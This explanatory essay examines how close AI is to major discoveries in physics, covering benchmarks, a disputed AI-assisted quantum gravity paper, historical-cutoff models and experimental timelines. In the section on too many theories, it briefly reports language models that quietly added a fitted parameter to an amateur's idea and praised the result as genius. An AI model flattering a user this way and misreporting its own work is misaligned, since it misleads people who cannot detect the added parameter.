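One of those problems bears on whether AI can find its own questions. Zinner (2026) explains in *The Grind Makes the Scientist* that Schwartz prompted Claude to look for uses of the toolkit outside physics. The search led to an equation that the ecologist Rampal Etienne had published in 2005 to test whether chance alone could explain the mix of tree species in a forest. Nobody had been able to evaluate it for large forests. Using census data from an island in Panama, Schwartz and Claude calculated that the mix changes 4.5 times faster than the theory of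 pure chance allows. Claude helped find a question worth answering, but Etienne had already posed it, and Schwartz had told Claude what sort of thing to look for.

Other physicists have had similar experiences using AI for calculations. Claude reproduced the doctoral thesis of Emre Onur Kahya, of Istanbul Technical University, in 10 hours. Igor Klebanov, a professor at Princeton, told Miller and Chang that his students talk to AI almost constantly.

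The effect also shows in the number of papers. From January to October 2026, physicists submitted about 30% more papers in high-energy theory to the preprint server arXiv than in the same months of 2025. In the previous twenty years, the largest annual increase had been 8%. The timing suggests that AI caused most of the jump, although a count of papers cannot prove it. Schwartz thinks that many of the new papers are badly written but scientifically sound. Nobody has time to read them all, so he may be wrong, and an important result could go unnoticed for a while.

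Some physicists already act as though the forecast were true. Janna Levin, a theoretical astrophysicist at Barnard College, is hurrying to finish a project before AI can do it, and shares few details in case someone else gives the idea to a model. Karch says that anyone with a big idea now has to keep quieter about it. Raju has stopped taking doctoral students until he has a clearer idea of what they would face.

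### From exercises to discoveries

The argument for a breakthrough within a year or two relies on what happened in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof came seven months after AI models solved more than half of the First Proof problems, which were of modest importance. Chandra and colleagues compare TheoPhysEval to First Proof because both used unpublished research problems. Leading models reached about 60% on TheoPhysEval in September, seven months after a similar result in mathematics. That lag fits the estimate of Aaronson's acquaintances.

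But First Proof required complete proofs, which people judged, while TheoPhysEval required only correct final numbers. The audit of CritPt also suggests that models had been good at physics calculations for some time before anyone measured this properly. If so, the lag on these calculations was shorter than seven months.

It is also unclear what kind of result the estimate that physics is six to twelve months behind refers to. If a level 3 result is enough, physics caught up within seven weeks of the Navier–Stokes proof, with Craig's lattice version of the Standard Model and the Yang–Mills existence proof. The estimate is a forecast only if it refers to a new theory or a confirmed claim about nature, at level 4 or 5. Counting from the Navier–Stokes proof, that result would be expected between March and September 2027.

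Mathematics is a poor guide to when AI will produce a new theory in physics. The famous results of 2026 show how quickly AI went from solving exercises to proving statements that people had already written down. None of them required a new theory, so they don't show how long that step takes.

*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives an example of what may be missing. In 1983 Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange regularity in the electrical behaviour of thin layers in a strong magnetic field. No computer could directly calculate the motion of so many interacting electrons, so Laughlin guessed the form of their joint quantum state from its symmetry and how it had to behave in limiting cases. The guess was right and won him a Nobel Prize. Today's agents could probably have tested his guess in an afternoon, but TheoPhysEval did not measure whether they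 could have come up with it.

A few newer tests come somewhat closer to research. *PHYRD* (2026) contains 63 problems on deriving a published result and 43 "Discover" problems on working out what happens when the assumptions change. The models' remaining failures include missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory, as well as algebra errors. Even the "Discover" problems start from an existing paper, so most would count as level 1 or 2.

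Others use questions that nobody has answered. In June 2026 Malinowski tested AI on open questions from a single week of quantum physics preprints. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unresolved problems from the literature of mathematics and theoretical physics, with background for each. A model can't have memorised the answers, and solving one would be a small piece of research. However, people still chose and worded all the questions, and *OpenProblemBench* favours problems whose solutions are comparatively easy to check.

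### Why no breakthrough has followed

Chandra and colleagues themselves ask why agents that calculate so well have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They posted their paper in October, before OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills proof, which some people would count as such a breakthrough. But at the end of November, Guokr reported that there was still no major discovery in physics due to AI.

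It may be too soon to expect a major result. OpenAI published its safety report on Astra on 3 September. Tilloy (2026) writes in *The short age of dragon riders* that in about August, publicly available models became better than most theoretical physicists, including the author, at most technical tasks. A physicist who began an ambitious project then might well still be working on it. This explanation is plausible but will become less so with each month without a major result.

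Another possible explanation is that nobody has spent enough on computing. The Navier–Stokes proof cost over a million times as much as a correct answer on TheoPhysEval, and Chandra and colleagues expect harder physics problems to need greater resources. If computing is the main constraint, a breakthrough could come soon after a company decides to pay for it. But running thousands of agents in parallel helps only if a person or program can tell which attempts have succeeded. Daniel Harlow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology doubts that this is possible for quantum gravity, where no computer can certify that a theory is the right one.

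Chandra and colleagues put most weight on the skills that their test leaves out. Before calculating anything, a physicist has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and work out how to answer that question with a calculation. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. In the group's experience, current agents are bad at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. The group says that these are impressions it can't quantify. Tilloy also has the impression that the models carry out a clear plan beautifully but are worse than the best researchers at thinking of questions or getting out of a dead end.

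Tilloy nevertheless expects this weakness to disappear soon. Models trained by rewarding successful attempts don't depend on human examples and can go beyond human ability. The AI companies already have stronger models than the public does, and they have far more computing power than they used to train the current ones. Tilloy thinks this extra computing power is enough for two more generations of improvement without any new ideas.

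The weak point in this argument is that it is easy to reward a model for a correct proof but much harder to reward it for choosing an interesting problem, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Training on hard problems could still help indirectly, since a long proof requires a model to decide which intermediate questions to pursue, and training rewards models that decide well. Schwartz's forecast probably depends most on whether that ability carries over to choosing a research topic, which is not yet known.

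Ginsberg argued in March that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while the best physicists give a different one. That may be true of a single answer, but the objection is weaker against a system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps the few that pass a check, as the programs behind several of the year's results did. According to Chua, Ginsberg also thinks AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. Ginsberg and Schwartz therefore disagree about whether it will take one year or ten.

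AI may well write complete physics papers alone by summer 2027, as Schwartz forecasts. It already does most of the separate tasks involved, and the problems in TheoPhysEval resemble those behind what the organisers call "incremental papers". But an incremental paper is not a breakthrough, and the extra papers of 2026 included no major discovery by AI. There is much less evidence for Schwartz's forecast that AI will take most of the creative steps by the same date. Raju expects the present arrangement, in which AI calculates and people think, to last at least a few months, and says he doesn't know what will happen after that.

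## The view that the deepest questions lack clear wording and a way to check answers

Having AI calculate while people think would save little time in quantum gravity, if Daniel Harlow is right. Harlow, who studies black holes, says that most of the work is deciding what to do. Huxiu quotes his estimate that 95% of a project may be over by the time there is something to calculate. In that case, an AI that did all the calculations instantly would shorten the project by 5%.

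The black hole information problem shows what the 95% can contain. In 1993 Don Page worked out that if information survives, the entropy of a black hole's radiation must rise at first and later fall. For 26 years nobody knew how to derive the fall from a theory of gravity. In 2019 theorists found that they should calculate

S(R) = min ext [ A(∂I)/4Għ + S_matter(R ∪ I) ]

where R is the radiation, I is a region of space called an island, A(∂I) is the area of the island's boundary, G is Newton's constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. (The speed of light and Boltzmann's constant are 1.) Theorists look for islands that make the bracket stationary and take the smallest value. Early in the black hole's life, having no island gives the smallest value, and the entropy rises. Later an island inside the black hole gives a smaller one, and the entropy falls. With the formula in hand, finding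 the moment of the change is an exercise. TheoPhysEval contains a problem of this kind, and the best AI agents solved it.

Harlow's percentage probably understates how useful AI is, because thinking and calculating are not separate stages. A theorist often finds out that an idea is wrong by working out a small consequence of it, and an agent can now do dozens of these trial calculations in a day. But somebody still has to recognise which results are interesting.

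According to Guokr, Harlow also argues that nobody can provide a machine-checked certificate for the theory of quantum gravity, because it is unclear what the rules are. Mathematicians mostly agree on the assumptions from which a Lean proof starts, but physicists disagree about the assumptions in quantum gravity, so two theories that contradict each other could both pass a machine check.

Matthew Ginsberg, who objects that a language model gives the consensus answer, is also quoted by Chua as saying that "asking questions is the essence of being a good physicist" and that only people can do it so far. The four speakers at the March session ended up largely agreeing that the human contribution is what they called taste, creativity or asking good questions. Ginsberg's objection about consensus is strongest in the field Harlow describes, because no program can check the answers there and a model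 that tries thousands of unusual ideas has no obvious way to tell an original one from a bad one.

### A proposed quantum theory of gravity

Both arguments now have a test case. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, which appeared on 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposes a quantum version of general relativity in four dimensions, without matter. He developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (word fragments the model reads or writes). Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared the paper, and one post about it drew over a million views, according to VentureBeat.

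Chandrasekaran fixes no spacetime in advance, whereas most attempts to quantise gravity treat it as small ripples on a fixed spacetime. He starts with a causal diamond, the set of all points that can receive a signal from one event and send a signal to a later one. Two light cones bound this region, one opening from the earlier event and one closing on the later, and they meet at a surface called the corner.

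In general relativity, a physicist can't choose the initial state of gravity freely, because some of Einstein's equations, called constraints, restrict it. The constraints are hard to solve on an ordinary slice of space, but on a light cone they become ordinary differential equations along each ray, which a theorist can solve exactly. Two functions along each ray remain free, one for each polarisation of gravitational waves, together with some data at the corner. Chandrasekaran turns these free quantities into quantum operators.

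Other physicists were already working along these lines. In *Quantum Geometry of the Light Cone*, Wieland (2025) quantised the gravitational waves on a light cone using a separate algebra for each ray. Chandrasekaran himself had worked with Edward Witten and others on algebras of observables in gravity. The acknowledgements credit Astra with help on calculations and proofs, but not with choosing the approach, which fits Harlow's account of where the work lies.

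The first result Chandrasekaran claims is that certain quantities stay finite even when he includes waves of arbitrarily short wavelength, although the usual expansion in powers of G gives an infinity at the second order. This is less strange than it sounds. A simple integral behaves in the same way:

∫₀^∞ dk/(1 + Gk²) = π/(2√G)

The answer is finite, but expanding the fraction as 1 − Gk² + G²k⁴ − … and then integrating term by term gives infinity for every term. In Chandrasekaran's theory, focusing keeps the answer finite. Gravitational waves make light rays converge, and the shortest waves would do so most strongly.

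Focusing also provides a way to measure the size of the region, which he calls a gravitational clock. Take a ray that starts close to the earlier event and travels out to the corner, and suppose for simplicity that the corner is a sphere of radius R. Let v be the radius the ray has reached, as a fraction of R, starting from a small value ε. The reading of the clock is

u = R ∫ e^Ξ(v) dv, with v from ε to 1

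where Ξ(v) is the focusing that the ray has accumulated by the time it reaches v. If there are no gravitational waves, Ξ is zero and u = R(1 − ε). Waves can only make Ξ positive and the reading larger. A region whose clock reads at most ℓ therefore has R ≤ ℓ/(1 − ε), and the area of its corner can't exceed 4πℓ²/(1 − ε)².

Chandrasekaran then argues that only finitely many independent quantum states fit below this ceiling. If there were infinitely many, infinitely many of them would have almost the same corner area. A boost at the corner, which changes the relative speed of the two sides, affects each state according to its area, so it would affect all of these states in almost the same way. That would contradict how gravitons on opposite sides of the corner should be correlated.

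Several familiar results follow from the finite number of states. One is Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking's formula for a black hole's entropy, A/4Għ, where A is the area of its horizon. Another is a smaller correction, proportional to the logarithm of the area, that Ashoke Sen had calculated by a different method. The theory also yields Einstein's equations at low energies, including the first quantum corrections. Its new prediction is that the corner's area takes only certain separate values. No experiment could detect this, so for now physicists have to judge the theory by its derivations.

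### What the critics dispute

Within a day, Oppenheim (2026) argued in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper is by a serious physicist but does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim is not neutral, since he is a theorist of gravity who proposes a rival, "postquantum" theory. He accepts that the classical part of the work looks sound, but objects to what happens when Chandrasekaran makes it quantum.

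Part of the problem is that a classical theory doesn't determine a quantum one. If x is position and p is momentum, quantum mechanics requires xp − px = iħ, so the order of multiplication matters. The classical quantity x²p² could become (x²p² + p²x²)/2 or xp²x, which differ by ħ². Different choices can give different theories. Solving the constraints before quantising, as Chandrasekaran does, may also give a different result from quantising first. He lists both as open questions in the paper.

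Oppenheim suggests three quick checks for any candidate theory, and thinks that this one fails all of them.

The first is whether it obtains a black hole's entropy by counting microstates, the underlying quantum states. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran uses an older argument instead, and that the claim it relies on, that there are finitely many states, is circular.

He also asks whether the theory has the basic symmetry of general relativity, under which physics doesn't depend on the coordinates used to label points in spacetime. In Oppenheim's reading, Chandrasekaran assumes this symmetry as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies all his axioms.

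Finally, the theory should reduce to general relativity where quantum effects are small. Chandrasekaran's derivation depends on a Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a quantum state changes over time, but Oppenheim objects that Chandrasekaran never constructs one.

For a wider check, Oppenheim had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of quantisation and compare the paper with each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim knows the subject well enough to be confident of the general conclusion, but he didn't check every detail of the agents' work. The tally is weak evidence, especially since another company's model produced some of the calculations under review.

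The most detailed criticism came on 29 November, in Christopher Mogni's *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (2026). Mogni concludes that the original paper establishes neither that any quantum states fit below the limit on the clock nor that their number is finite.

His first argument uses the uncertainty principle. The focusing Ξ comes from adding up squares of the shear, which is the distortion that a gravitational wave produces in a bundle of light rays. Let X and Y be two suitable averages of the shear over the same short stretch of a ray, of length h. In quantum theory X and Y can't both be small. For weak waves around a round corner of fixed area, Mogni finds that every state obeys

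⟨X²⟩ + ⟨Y²⟩ ≥ c/h

where the angle brackets denote averages in the state and c is a positive constant. The focusing is at least a quarter of the left-hand side. Since h can be as small as one likes, the focusing is infinite in every state, and no state has a finite clock reading. The region that was supposed to have finitely many states has none at all.

Physicists often deal with an infinity like this by subtracting the part that is present even in empty space. But after the subtraction Ξ could be negative, and the ceiling on the area requires it to be positive. Mogni proves that in the weak-wave approximation, under some standard assumptions, infinitely many states would then fit below any limit above the lowest possible reading. So this version of the clock allows too many states, while the other allows too few. He adds that neither result automatically carries over to the full theory,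 in which the waves affect one another and the corner fluctuates.

Mogni also agrees with Oppenheim that the counting argument is circular as it stands. Chandrasekaran joins the two halves of the region by summing contributions from all the states at the corner. Once the area is bounded above, each state contributes at least a fixed positive amount, so the sum is finite only if the number of states is finite. Assuming that the sum is finite therefore assumes the conclusion. An independent proof that the sum converges would repair the argument.

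Chandrasekaran concedes part of this. He writes that a fully rigorous proof about the clock "remains to be done". He also has not yet calculated how two gravitons scatter off each other, which he calls an important test. He gives an integral for the simplest case, in which they leave at right angles to their original direction, but evaluating it requires working out how the gravitons alter the spacetime they move through.

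By early December the published assessments were unfavourable, though no critic had shown that the full theory is inconsistent. The physics blog atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026) also found important issues to settle before anyone could claim success. Chandrasekaran's paper is a long way from level 4. Readers also cannot tell whether the work was AI-led, because Chandrasekaran does not say which steps came from Astra.

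The case also shows that some checking is possible. In only four days, Mogni turned a vague doubt into a precise question about whether the full theory contains even one state with finite focusing. Finding such a state would disprove Mogni's conjecture, but if the uncertainty relation still holds in the full theory, Chandrasekaran's clock fails. This is a mathematical problem of the sort that AI systems solved throughout 2026, and it doesn't require a collider. An unfavourable answer could quickly refute the theory, but a favourable one would show only that it is consistent so far.

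### Could a model from 1911 have found general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test separates Harlow's two difficulties, because the model would have to find the right question and concepts by itself, but its examiners could easily recognise the answer.

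Much of the material for general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and two years later he realised that a person in free fall does not feel gravity. Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces was half a century old, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had developed the calculus that goes with it. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody had yet combined these into the idea that gravity is the curvature of spacetime.

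The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha points out that today's leading models can't take the test, because they have read many accounts of the answer. He adds that scientists of the time could not have written a comprehensible prompt that led to the greatest discoveries, such as calculus, evolution or special relativity. An examiner who asks for "a theory in which gravity is geometry" reveals the hardest step. A fair prompt might describe only Mercury's orbit and the puzzle of free fall, and ask what follows.

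Several groups have tried to build the necessary models from scratch. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes how Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text and asked it to work out quantum mechanics. Hugging Face's *GPT-1905* documents a later variant, trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. Its training text covers Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron and Max Planck's early work, but not special relativity or the photon.

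A larger model, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and comes from a team led by Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine. According to Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?*, the team measured how surprising later events were to the model, gave it programming problems although its training text predated digital computers, and compared it with a twin trained on modern text. They also had to deal with later material leaking into the training data, for example through a modern preface to an old book. The model's cutoff is too late for Hassabis's purpose, since general relativity was front-page news in 1919.

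TypewriterLM's cutoff of 1913 is the nearest to 1911. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well such models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. It uses bits per byte, the amount of information a model needs to reconstruct each byte of text, which is about one character. A lower number means a better prediction.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff |
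|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 3.29 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1, a modern model | 8 | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

Each model is worse at predicting text from after its cutoff, by 30% for TypewriterLM and about 40% for the other three. This suggests the cutoffs mostly kept later text out of the training data, but predicting ordinary prose has little to do with inventing a theory of gravity. Even a 1913 cutoff is slightly too late for a strict test, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a first draft of general relativity that year.

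None of these models has derived general relativity, but they are too weak for the failure to mean much. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well language models represent the past. Talkie-1930 did best in every category when the test measured the probabilities that models assigned to answers. When the models had to write their answers, Talkie's conversational version scored somewhat higher than Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash for sounding authentic (32.1% against 27.4%), but far lower on knowledge questions (22.6% against 98.2%). Discovering relativity would have required more knowledge of the period than that.

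A bigger budget would not fully solve this, because there is too little old text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times as many as GPT-1905 had. A developer could try to make up the difference with mathematical problems, which a computer can generate and check without using any physics. Until somebody does, no one will have properly carried out the 1911 test, though it is a good idea. Passing it would be strong evidence that AI can decide what to calculate, which Harlow describes as most of the work, but a weak model's failure is almost no evidence that AI can't.

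### How far consistency can go

Physicists who are more hopeful about AI can answer that experiments were never the only way to reject a theory. A new theory of gravity has to be consistent, conserve energy, and agree with existing theories wherever those have been successful, and these conditions rule out nearly every candidate.

General relativity is the best example. Once a physicist accepts that gravity is the geometry of spacetime, very few equations are possible. One side must describe curvature and the other must describe matter. Since energy and momentum are conserved, the divergence of the matter side is zero, so that of the curvature side must be zero as well. In 1971 David Lovelock proved that in four dimensions, if the curvature side may contain only the metric (which gives distances in spacetime) and its first two derivatives, the result has to be

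G_μν + Λ g_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

Here g_μν is the metric, G_μν is Einstein's measure of curvature, T_μν describes matter and energy, and c is the speed of light. Agreement with Newton's theory for weak gravity determines the factor 8πG/c⁴. Only the cosmological constant, Λ, remains free, and its value has to come from observation.

Constraints like these guided Einstein, but they also misled him. In 1913 he and Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly thought the equations disagreed with Newton's theory for weak gravity. Under their draft theory, Mercury's orbit would rotate by only an extra 18 arcseconds per century. In November 1915 Einstein returned to the rejected equations, completed them and obtained 43, which matched an observation that was decades old. This convinced him that the theory was right.

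An AI working only from what was known in 1911 could have made the same comparison. An AI working on quantum gravity would have much less to compare with, because there is no unexplained measurement that physicists agree comes from it. The closest equivalent would be to derive one of the numbers that the Standard Model takes from measurement. Many theorists would immediately take seriously a theory that did this, even if its other predictions could not be tested.

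Constraints can still cast doubt on particular proposals. In 2012 Sen noted that the logarithmic correction to the entropy of an ordinary black hole appeared to disagree with the value from loop quantum gravity, a rival of string theory. The correction depends only on how gravity behaves at low energies, so every candidate theory has to reproduce it. Chandrasekaran's theory passes a real test by matching Sen's result, but any correct theory would match it too, so this can't show that his is the right one.

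AI has started to use this kind of argument too. Claude derived its bound on the lightest black hole in a universe with two dimensions of space by using only consistency conditions to rule out theories. Huxiu reports that Claude borrowed a method from the problem of packing spheres in higher dimensions, and that Lean checked the result. Ruling out theories doesn't require knowing which one is true, and it can give a definite answer each time.

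It is unclear how much would be left after all the exclusions. String theory includes both gravity and quantum mechanics, but a common estimate reported by Guokr is that it allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ different universes, and nobody knows whether ours is among them. If AI found several consistent theories, each with its own adjustable parts, physicists still couldn't tell which of them, if any, describes our universe. But nobody has written down a complete theory that demonstrably describes a universe like ours, with its particles and its positive cosmological constant. An AI-produced theory that did so and passed every known test would be an enormous achievement, whether or not an experiment could confirm it, and might reach level 4.

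The lack of good questions may be easier to overcome. Matthew Schwartz regards it as temporary, and even Ginsberg thinks it may be. A developer could train a model to choose questions by giving it papers from 1990, hiding everything later, and rewarding it for picking out the problems that turned out to matter. Citation counts are the obvious measure of what mattered, but they would partly teach the model to follow fashion, which is what Ginsberg complains about. A better measure would be whether a question led to results that nobody had expected, but that is harder to automate.

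### Too many theories to read

AI already produces theories faster than anyone can judge them. Zenodo is an open archive where people can deposit papers without review. Huxiu reports that a German physicist counted its papers on unified field theories for a popular video and found the number had grown more than 300-fold in two years. The count is second-hand and has no starting figure, so the total could still be modest if there were only a handful of such papers to begin with.

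The same article describes a Reddit forum for people who do physics with language models. One user admitted that whenever he asked a model to test his ideas, it slipped in an adjustable parameter, got a suspiciously good fit to the data and called the result a work of genius. An amateur without the training to notice the extra parameter has no reason to doubt the praise.

Most physicists never look at Zenodo, so the deposits there take up little of their time. The growth in professional papers is harder to ignore, even if many of them are sound. Scott Aaronson compares the situation to an endless buffet, where a person can digest only so much even if all the food is excellent. The atdotde blogger writes that nobody has time to read papers any more, and skimmed Chandrasekaran's paper before discussing it with Claude. Oppenheim used AI agents to go through it.

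The field will probably cope as these two physicists have. An AI referee can read a hundred pages in minutes and compare them with decades of literature, and it may well check a definite calculation more reliably than a tired human referee. There is much less evidence that it can be trusted to judge whether an assumption is reasonable. Wrongly rejecting a theory is also worse than wrongly passing one, because specialists lose only a few days on a theory that should have been rejected, while perhaps nobody will ever read a paper that should have passed.

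For now, whether experts examine a new theory depends a good deal on publicity. Chandrasekaran's paper received detailed criticism within days, but OpenAI executives had shared it, which few authors can count on. He also thanks more than a dozen well-known theorists for discussions and comments on the draft. If an unknown author had posted the same theory on Zenodo, probably no expert would have read it yet.

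Oppenheim expects more false alarms and has proposed a partial remedy. Specialists in each approach to quantum gravity would publish a list of its obstacles, and anyone making a new proposal would have to explain how it deals with them. He has done this for his own theory. Such lists would let readers, human or AI, discard weak papers quickly. They would also turn part of a loosely worded problem into definite problems, which AI has been much better at solving.

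## The view that experiments will set the pace

A theory of quantum gravity that overcame every known obstacle would still need a measurement to show that it describes the universe. According to Guokr, Andreas Karch thinks physics has plenty of ideas and is stuck because it lacks experiments. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, told Miller and Chang that consistent theories have to be tested against nature to decide between them. If they are right, better AI will give physicists more theories to choose from without helping them find out much sooner which one is true.

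### How far quantum gravity is from a test

Quantum gravity is the extreme case. Its effects on colliding particles should become strong near the Planck energy,

E = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

where a GeV is roughly the energy contained in the mass of a proton. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons at 13,600 GeV, so a direct test needs about 10¹⁵ times as much. With magnets of the same strength, the radius of a collider grows in proportion to its energy. The LHC has a radius of 4.3 km, and its successor would need one of about 400 light years.

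Indirect tests are easier. In some proposals, high-energy light travels very slightly slower than low-energy light. If the fractional difference is the photon's energy divided by the Planck energy, a 1,000 GeV photon that has travelled for two billion years arrives about five seconds late. In 2022 the LHAASO observatory in China recorded a burst of gamma rays from about that far away. It found no delay, and the data rule out even an effect ten times weaker. But most theories of quantum gravity don't clearly predict a delay, so the result ruled out only a few.

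In 2017 two groups proposed another test, which would show whether gravity can entangle two tiny masses, as it should if gravity is quantum. Each mass would weigh about 10⁻¹⁴ kg and would have to be in two places at once. In early 2026 physicists in Vienna reported putting metal clusters in two places at once, but the clusters were about 30 million times too light for the test. Even if the test detected entanglement, physicists would not learn from it which quantum theory of gravity is correct.

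### From prediction to confirmation

Past predictions show how long confirmation can take. The table splits each delay into the time before and after somebody had a workable plan for the observation. The dates of the plans are a matter of judgement.

| Prediction | Made | Confirmed | Total years | Before a workable plan | Building and measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds | 1915 | 1919 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
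| The neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| The Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 | 56 | 43 |
| Bose–Einstein condensation, in which most atoms of a cold gas share one quantum state | 1925 | 1995 | 70 | 51 | 19 |

Astronomers already knew how to test the bending of starlight when Einstein calculated it, and only had to wait for a suitable eclipse and the end of a war. In 1951, Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan began working out how to detect a neutrino. Theorists explained in 1976 how experimenters could recognise a Higgs boson, but CERN approved the LHC only in 1994 and started it in 2008. Once the LHC was running properly, physicists found the particle in little more than two years. In 1972, Rainer Weiss analysed the noise in a laser detector for gravitational waves, and in 1976 two American physicists proposed that cold hydrogen gas could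 form a condensate.

Building and measuring took 107 of the 247 years in the table. Physicists did not spend all of the other 140 thinking, because some experiments needed tools that did not exist yet. Reines and Cowan needed a nuclear reactor, which nobody had until 1942. The teams that detected gravitational waves and made the first condensate needed lasers, which date from 1960. The essential tool existed without a plan for using it for 9 years in the case of the neutrino, 12 for gravitational waves and 16 for the condensate. Adding the 12 years for the Higgs boson gives 49, a fifth of the total. A brilliant AI might have saved most of those years, but to save many more, it would have had to invent the reactor and the laser earlier or speed up construction.

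Theory can also lag behind experiment. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for 56 years before general relativity explained it. Physicists took 46 years to find a theory of superconductivity, and after 40 years they still lack one for the high-temperature kind, despite an enormous number of measurements. In June 2025, physicists at Fermilab published their final measurement of the muon's magnetism, which is about four times as precise as the best theoretical prediction. Only a better calculation can show whether the two disagree. Karch's diagnosis doesn't fit these cases, and AI could make progress on them without any new instrument.

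### The instruments due by 2035

For questions that do need new data, the dates are mostly known.

| Instrument | Main targets | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| JUNO, China | Which neutrino is heaviest | Running since August 2025; needs about six years of data |
| Vera C. Rubin Observatory, Chile | Dark matter and dark energy | First images in June 2025; ten-year survey |
| Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, NASA | Dark energy | Launch due no later than May 2027 |
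| Hyper-Kamiokande, Japan | Neutrinos and the decay of protons | Data from about 2028 |
| High-Luminosity LHC, CERN | The Higgs boson and new particles | Shutdown from mid-2026; collisions again from 2030 |
| DUNE, United States | Neutrinos | Neutrino beam from about 2031 |
| LISA, European Space Agency | Gravitational waves from giant black holes | Launch in 2035 |
| Einstein Telescope, Europe | Gravitational waves | 2035 at the earliest |

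Large scientific projects tend to run late. The James Webb Space Telescope launched in 2021, 14 years after its first planned date. Finished instruments also need time to collect data. The JUNO detector, for example, records only about 50 neutrinos a day from the reactors it monitors.

Theories that predict a particle too heavy for the LHC have the worst prospects of being tested soon. CERN would like to build a 91 km ring, but it would collide electrons first, from the late 2040s, and would not reach record proton energies until about 2070. Whether AI produced such a theory in 2027 or 2037 would make little difference to when it could be tested.

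### Data that already exist

Physicists don't always need a new instrument, because old ones have left huge archives of data. LEP, the collider that occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000, recorded millions of collisions that few people still study. An analysis typically takes a student or young researcher years, and much of that time is spent writing code.

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents received a short description of what to measure. They planned the analysis, chose which collisions to use, estimated the background and the uncertainties, and wrote the report. To avoid biasing their results, physicists hide the crucial data until they have fixed their method, and the agents had to do the same. They began with simulated data, moved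 on to a random 10% of the real data, and then needed a person's approval to use the rest. Other agents reviewed each stage. One of them saw only the task and the draft, so that it would judge the work like an outside referee.

The agents produced the first measurement of the Lund plane with LEP data. The Lund plane maps how a quark sheds energy by plotting the angle and momentum of each emission. Theorists already understand this physics well, so the measurement is new but is not a new claim about nature. Moreno and colleagues present most of their other analyses as demonstrations rather than scientific results, and insist that experts must check anything the agents find. They also mention a separate test, Collider-Bench, in which no agent reliably beat a system that had a physicist's help.

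Astronomers have searched their archives on a larger scale. In January 2026 David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency reported running a neural network over nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope in two and a half days. They checked the top candidates themselves and found more than 1,300 odd-looking objects, over 800 of which no one had described before. Most were merging galaxies and other known types. Smidt describes a network called Aframe that detects gravitational-wave signals within seconds of their arrival, in time for other telescopes to look for a flash of light.

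AI can't recover data that was never archived. The LHC's detectors register up to 30 million collisions a second, and within microseconds their electronics pass on about one in 4,000 and discard the rest. If a new particle left traces that the electronics were not set to recognise, most of the evidence is gone.

Easier analysis also produces more false alarms, because physicists can run more searches. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, points out that nobody can be perfectly confident in data, as Lean allows them to be in a proof. Even at particle physicists' standard of one false alarm in 3.5 million tries, a million independent searches of data containing nothing new would have about a 25% chance of producing at least one. Physicists can guard against this by looking for the same signal in another detector's archive. LEP had four detectors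 and the LHC has two large general-purpose ones, so in some cases physicists could confirm a discovery without taking any new data.

### Small experiments

Some parts of physics can be studied without a data archive or a giant machine. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, studied dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing small solid particles, like the material in Saturn's rings. They suspended between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in argon and tracked them in three dimensions, with one recording lasting 49 seconds.

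The physicists trained three neural networks together to reproduce every particle's acceleration from the tracks. One represented the force between each pair of particles, another the force from the surroundings, and the third the drag of the gas. On tracks they had not seen, the networks accounted for over 99% of the variation in all five experiments. The physicists had no known answer to compare with, so they calculated each particle's mass separately from the drag and from the forces between particles, and the two values agreed.

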